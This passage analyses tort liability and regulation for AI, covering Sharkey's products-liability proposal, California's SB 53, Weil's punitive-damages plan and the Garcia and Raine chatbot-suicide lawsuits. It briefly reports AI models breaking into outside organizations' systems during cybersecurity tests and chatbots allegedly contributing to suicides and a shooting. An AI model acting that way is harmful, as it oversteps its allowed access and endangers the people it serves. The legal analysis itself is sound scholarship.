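Kim (2026) argues that treating medical AI as a device is a mistake. The FDA's lighter review route depends on a device's equivalence to an older one, and Kim considers that idea fundamentally incompatible with machine learning. The objection counts more against the FDA's procedures than against Sharkey's division of labor, since a weak review is a reason to keep lawsuits available.

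Sharkey doesn't think regulators should wait for those lawsuits before acting. She cites 23andMe as a warning. The FDA ordered the company to stop marketing its DNA tests in 2013 and allowed some back on the market in 2017, but by then the company had a head start in genetic data. She is concerned here with privacy and competition, which a tort suit over a physical injury would have done little to protect.

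### Does strict review leave room for lawsuits?

Sharkey favors strict review before sale and lawsuits afterward, but by her own account strict review displaces many of those lawsuits. She writes that premarket approval of a high-risk AI device "would preempt products liability claims", and she makes no exception in that sentence for new evidence. Taken literally, this means approval would bar lawsuits over the most dangerous devices, where an undiscovered risk could do the most harm.

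Her model supports a narrower reading, under which approval bars suits only over the risks that the FDA examined. That reading makes the two halves of her proposal compatible, because the review deals with hazards that trials can find and lawsuits deal with the rest. But *Riegel* doesn't limit the bar that way. Under *Riegel*, a claim is barred if it would add to the federal requirements, even if the evidence behind it is new. The exception for companies that break FDA rules allows some suits over newly discovered risks, since those rules include duties to report injuries. To allow the rest, Congress would have to amend the 1976 statute or the Court would have to read it differently.

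The conflict is milder for AI devices that get a light review. Sharkey expects the FDA's growing flexibility to leave "ample room" for suits over them. A device that changes after approval should also produce more evidence that the agency has never seen. No federal agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot, so a lawsuit over one would not conflict with an agency's review.

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest a compromise for industries in which society gains more from innovation than the innovators do. They argue that compliance with safety standards should sometimes bar liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. For Sharkey's purposes, a reduced penalty has a clear advantage over a bar because the case would still go through discovery. But if the reduction were too large, few lawyers would take the case.

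### What the new state laws require

Sharkey wrote in September 2024 that ex ante rules for AI had "yet to be enacted". California enacted some a year later. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

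Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

None of this requires a developer to get permission, so it can publish its risk summary and release the model on the same day. Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final act requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

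New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits let outsiders examine a developer's practices, but they are a much weaker check than the FDA's power to keep a product off the market.

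California's act overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk, and its official summary mentions no limit on tort suits. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, so an injured person who wants compensation still has to sue. The act may help with that suit, because a plaintiff's lawyer can compare what a developer did with what it promised in its published framework. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, and a court could order the developer to hand it over during that time.

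The act does much less about everyday injuries. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave one user fatal advice about a medicine, the developer would normally have nothing to report. Discovery in a lawsuit is still more likely to bring such a case to light.

Even the incidents that developers report will stay largely out of public view. The secrecy provisions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempt the reports from public-records requests, though the state will issue an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Officials will learn what happened, which is part of what Sharkey wants from a feedback loop, but future plaintiffs will learn much less.

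### Trading one system for the other

Congress could override the states. California's act would let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal standard at least as strict. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that an AI bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would override some state laws (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

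The wording of a federal AI statute matters a great deal to Sharkey's proposal, because *Riegel* shows that a clause displacing state "requirements" can eliminate tort claims without mentioning lawsuits. If Congress used similar language for AI without creating a serious federal review, developers could get the protection that medical device makers now get only after 1,200 hours of scrutiny. Her agency reference model would not allow this, because the agency would not have considered any evidence.

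Some opponents of regulation propose the opposite trade, in which companies accept liability and avoid regulation. Marcus (2026) objected to this in September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, after the investor David Sacks promoted an interview in which Joe Lonsdale called for liability and attacked regulation. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but doesn't consider that an argument against regulation. Aviation is subject to both liability and regulation, and he thinks it needs both.

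Senator Josh Hawley made the case for lawsuits to Marcus at a 2023 hearing. He said that the industries agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, and asked why not "just let people sue you". Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley answered that the threat of it is powerful in itself. Hawley has a point about deterrence, since a company may change its behavior long before any verdict. Delay does more harm to litigation's ability to inform regulators, because they can't use documents that the parties are still fighting over. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation, as Sharkey does.

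### Harms that no company could pay for

The philosopher and tort scholar Keating, in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, argues that tort law is weakest against the worst injuries because it works by making people repair the harm they do, and a death can't be repaired. In most states, wrongful-death damages include nothing for the value of the life to the person who lost it, and relatives recover mainly for their own losses. Keating cites New York City jury verdicts from 1984 to 1993, which averaged a little over $1 million for a death and more than $3 million for injuries that the victim survived. If damages are supposed to put a price on carelessness, that price is lower when the victim dies than when the victim survives.

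Courts can add punitive damages, but they reserve them mainly for seriously wrongful conduct, so these damages often won't apply to a driver who kills someone by glancing away from the road for a second. Keating would therefore have legislatures and agencies regulate deadly risks directly. He defends federal safety standards that demand more care than cost-benefit analysis would justify. He and Sharkey disagree about how much precaution to require, but they agree that regulators are needed.

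AI could also cause harm on a scale that would bankrupt any developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example in Noema of a system that kills a million people. Once a company faces ruin, a larger potential disaster gives it no further financial reason to be careful. In Shavell's terms, the developer's assets (y) are tiny compared with the harm (h), and regulation should take over.

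In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still can.

Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million, and a one-in-100 chance of causing a $500,000 accident. To make the developer account for the full $1 million in advance, the court would have to add $100 million to the award for the smaller accident, because 1/100 × $100 million = $1 million. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to fix the flaw before either event.

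Present law doesn't allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 post by Weil, explains that plaintiffs generally have to prove negligence and that courts tightly limit punitive damages. He would change both rules. By February 2026 he was also calling for insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice for a talk he was giving.

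Weil's plan depends on a smaller accident happening first. In the discussion under his post, he conceded that developers might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants punitive damages to depend heavily on the link between the two, so that a company would owe the most when preventing the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely. A jury would have to estimate that link, along with the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A regulator would know no more at first, but it could order tests before the release.

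## Would liability make AI developers safer?

Sharkey's main examples of products liability in practice are turbines, drugs and medical devices. Critics reply that AI differs from all of these because it changes after release, its users help shape its output, and often nobody can explain why it produced that output. Sharkey answered these objections in two essays in 2024, arguing that AI's interactivity differs "more in degree than in kind" from problems that products liability has already handled.

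### After the sale

For AI systems that change, Sharkey relies on the duties that makers of medical products already have to test and warn after a sale. On the same principle, a developer has to keep testing a model after launch as well as before it.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A pill stays the same while doctors learn more about it, but a developer may retrain a chatbot every few weeks, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. However, a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can repair every copy overnight, which no turbine maker could do, so a court could reasonably expect a repair as well as a warning. A developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) cannot repair the copies people have downloaded.

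When users or other firms contribute to a harm, Sharkey would ask who was in the best position to prevent it, as the justices did in *DeVries*. She suggests that if the maker of an image generator learns that customers are retraining it on images of child abuse, the maker may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards, even though the customers supplied those images. She also compares a general-purpose model inside another firm's app to a component. If the model is defective, its developer may be liable to the app's users.

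### What would a safeguard have prevented?

Sharkey would have courts ask whether the user or the developer could better have prevented the harm. She argues that opacity is no obstacle to this, because a court can answer the question without tracing how the AI produced the output.

A court can decide a case without knowing how the model works internally, but it still needs an estimate of how likely a safeguard was to prevent the harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that two of his medicines are safe together, and he ends up in the hospital. His lawyer argues that the developer should have installed a filter that checks such answers against a pharmacist's database. An expert puts the man's question to the same model 1,000 times without the filter and 1,000 times with it. The model gives the dangerous answer 200 times without the filter and 80 times with it. The filter stops 60 percent of the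 dangerous answers, so it would more likely than not have stopped this one. If 120 dangerous answers had got through instead of 80, the filter would have stopped only 40 percent. The man could then lose, even if the filter was cheap and the developer was clearly the right party to install it.

The experiment works only if the developer has kept the version the man used and the expert can access it. It also can't show whether he would have taken both medicines anyway. That part of causation is even harder to establish when the harm is a suicide or a shooting. John Wihbey, a media scholar quoted in Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026), said the link between a technology and one person's injury is "not that easy to prove".

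Opacity can also help developers avoid liability because people are not usually liable for harm they couldn't foresee. A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted the obscure way its system went wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, rejects this defense, arguing that developers chose accuracy and efficiency over systems they could interpret and predict. It proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement when deciding whether the developer owed the victim a duty, but still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the harm.

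### Is a chatbot a product?

Sharkey's approach requires courts to treat AI as a product, a term they have traditionally reserved for tangible things. One federal appeals court rejected products claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers fell seriously ill, because it considered the book's content ideas and expression. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. Sharkey doubts this distinction can work for AI, which has already put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a mushroom. She would ask whether the reasons for products liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The standard version of ChatGPT would then count as a product, since everyone gets the same underlying code. A system trained on one law firm's files to imitate its work would look more like a service.

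### The case for negligence

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott argued that when a computer takes over a task people used to perform, courts should judge what it did by the negligence standard, comparing the machine with a person. He thinks strict liability would discourage technologies that make life safer, such as self-driving cars. Sharkey replies that the risk-utility test is already close to negligence.

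She also thinks products liability can hold AI to a higher standard than human performance. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human driver, and a $2 million software update would prevent 20 more deaths a year. Even though the car outperforms a careful human, a victim's family can still argue under the risk-utility test that it was defective without the update. Sharkey acknowledges that Abbott also suggests manufacturers should weigh the cost of such improvements, so the two may disagree less about self-driving cars than their labels imply.

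Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State, would focus on the people who build AI. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers the standard courts apply to doctors, who must follow the customs of their profession. Choi would reserve that standard for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and fulfills a vital social function. He complains that products liability treats an AI system as an object and plays down the human work behind it. Sharkey answers that a plaintiff can use evidence of that work, such as how the developer cleaned its training data or tested the model, to show the product is defective.

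Sharkey presents Choi as an advocate of malpractice law, but he doubts that AI is yet essential enough to qualify for it. He favors strict liability for the immediate term, with malpractice or ordinary negligence taking over as AI becomes part of everyday life, so he would at first be harder on developers than she is. By September 2024, in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*, he was calling for a negligence-based approach that he said courts could adopt without waiting for legislation.

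Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for a technology that can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent, and that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. A company that had to pay for every harm but couldn't charge for every benefit might hold back a useful model.

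He also objects that products liability covers too little of what developers do. It deals with products that companies sell or distribute, but developers can also cause harm by letting thieves copy their models or by using the models internally. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Those organizations would naturally complain about how Anthropic ran its tests, which fits a negligence claim better than a claim about a defective product.

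Ramakrishnan would extend developers' duty of care under negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries, when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. He would also add a malfunction rule to negligence law, borrowed from products liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, for example, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. That rule would bring his version of negligence fairly close to Sharkey's version of products liability.

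Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree more seriously about information. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately fix this. He calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers. A duty to test is only a partial answer, since it is hard to prove what a test would have shown if it was never run. Ramakrishnan therefore considers regulation urgent. Sharkey also wants regulation, but she wants lawsuits to inform it.

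### From one rule to several

In February 2026 Sharkey moved some way toward her critics. In *Untangling AI Liability*, a paper with Abraham due to appear in the California Law Review in 2027, she no longer offers a single framework. According to the abstract, it will more often than not be "unworkable" to treat all AI as a product, to treat it all as a service, or to give it all the kind of immunity that section 230 gives internet platforms. Abraham and Sharkey would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or legislation, depending on the use and the harm.

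Sharkey remains confident that existing law can handle opaque systems. Abraham and Sharkey argue that a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They say the same of some harms that have never fit naturally under products liability, such as defamation and invasion of privacy.

In 2024 Sharkey proposed products liability as the general framework for AI, with custom-made systems as a possible exception, but she now treats it as one option among several. The new position suits the variety of AI's harms better, but it is less predictable. An AI agent might give bad medical advice, draft a flawed contract and delete a customer's files by mistake, and the parties would first have to argue about which rule governed each error. A developer that can't tell which rule will apply can't easily tell how much care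 the law requires. Abraham and Sharkey recognize this difficulty. Tort law has moved toward uniform standards for centuries, and they say "the critical question" is whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, much as Sharkey had suggested in September 2024.

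The ruling binds no other court, and it came before Garcia had to prove anything. In January 2026, news broke that the company, its two founders and Google were likely to settle her case and several others (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). A settlement would leave no verdict on whether the design was defective or caused the death. In March 2026, it was still unclear whether courts would extend strict products liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Lawmakers may decide the question first, and EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes one attempt.

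### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, used ChatGPT from September 2024 until April 11, 2025, the day he died by suicide, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their complaint quoted his chats and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. His parents had found the chats on his phone, so the public learned of them on the first day of the case, without any discovery.

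OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Under Sharkey's approach, a breach of terms would not settle the matter, and a court would compare OpenAI's ability to prevent the harm with that of a teenager in crisis or his parents. If the flags worked as the complaint alleges, OpenAI had information that his parents lacked and could apparently have prevented the harm at lower cost. The parents would still have to show that a feasible safeguard would have prevented his death. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, lists causation and feasible alternative design among the limits on such claims.

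By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination can make discovery affordable because plaintiffs can share experts and documents. A suit filed in July 2026 alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal research, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, a page by the plaintiff's lawyers. If discovery produced that research and a court made it public, the suit would be a good example of the information-forcing that Sharkey describes.

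### Did the lawsuits change anything?

Both companies made changes after the suits began, but other people were putting pressure on them too.

| Date | What the company did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announced new protections for minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raines sued in August, and federal regulators demanded information in September |
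| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | California also passed a law on companion chatbots that month |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 | The Garcia ruling came in May, and senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors in October |

The timing of these changes is consistent with Sharkey's theory but does not show that the lawsuits caused them. Character.AI almost certainly designed its first protections before the day Garcia sued, although it may have known that the suit was coming. When it announced the ban on open-ended chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. AI Directory's *Lawsuits regulators treat AI chatbots like unsafe products* notes that the Federal Trade Commission had sent its demands to seven companies with consumer chatbots.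 OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to add parental controls even without the Raines' lawsuit. Internal emails or testimony linking a change to the fear of damages would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's disclosures count somewhat against Ramakrishnan's worry. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and two months later it published the estimate in the table. 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users is more than a million people. OpenAI disclosed these damaging facts while facing lawsuits over suicides, though it chose which facts to disclose.

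### The states join in

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states followed on October 14. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. State suits could avoid one weakness of private ones, because an attorney general has less reason than a grieving family to accept money in return for silence.

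Florida also shows how litigation can lead to regulation before a court has decided much. Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that by September 2026 the same official was seeking a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. This resembles Sharkey's feedback loop, except that no court has yet tested the accusations behind the proposal.

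OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a private suit over the same shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The suit resembles *Tarasoff*, the California case on therapists' duty to warn. But a therapist knows the patient, and the parties dispute whether OpenAI knew anything comparable about the gunman.

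### Whom would a jury blame?

If one of these cases reaches a jury, some jurors may want to blame the chatbot itself, which can't be a defendant or pay damages. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment on how people assign blame for AI harms. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories. In one, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, a man with kidney problems follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him, an editor puts an author's manuscript into an AI system that leaks it, and an AI agent deletes a business's files.

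The participants first divided the fault among the AI system, the company that deployed it, the user and the victim. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 percent) had blamed the AI in at least one. They gave 97 answers that blamed the AI, and in 71 of these (73 percent) they moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim, the user or both.

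Some of that shift is arithmetic, because the remaining parties' shares have to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found that extra blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

One participant's answers on the leaked manuscript show how this could affect incentives. The participant at first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to the AI. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, a company liable for its AI's share as well as its own would pay $55,000. In the second round, the participant raised the author's share to 25 percent and lowered the company's to 30 percent, so the company would pay $30,000. A company that expects such verdicts has less reason to pay for safeguards, even when it is the cheapest cost avoider.

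In a final round, the researchers taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, versus 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely let victims collect their whole award from any company or user that handled generative AI carelessly. This would protect victims when a user can't pay, but jurors could still shift the AI's blame to the victims.

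The participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. The researchers also wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the company played no part in causing the harm, so sparing it was not necessarily a mistake. But in the story of the deleted files, where the company did play a part, one participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to the AI and declined to put "separate blame" on the company. Defense lawyers would have good reason to describe a chatbot to such a juror as an independent actor.
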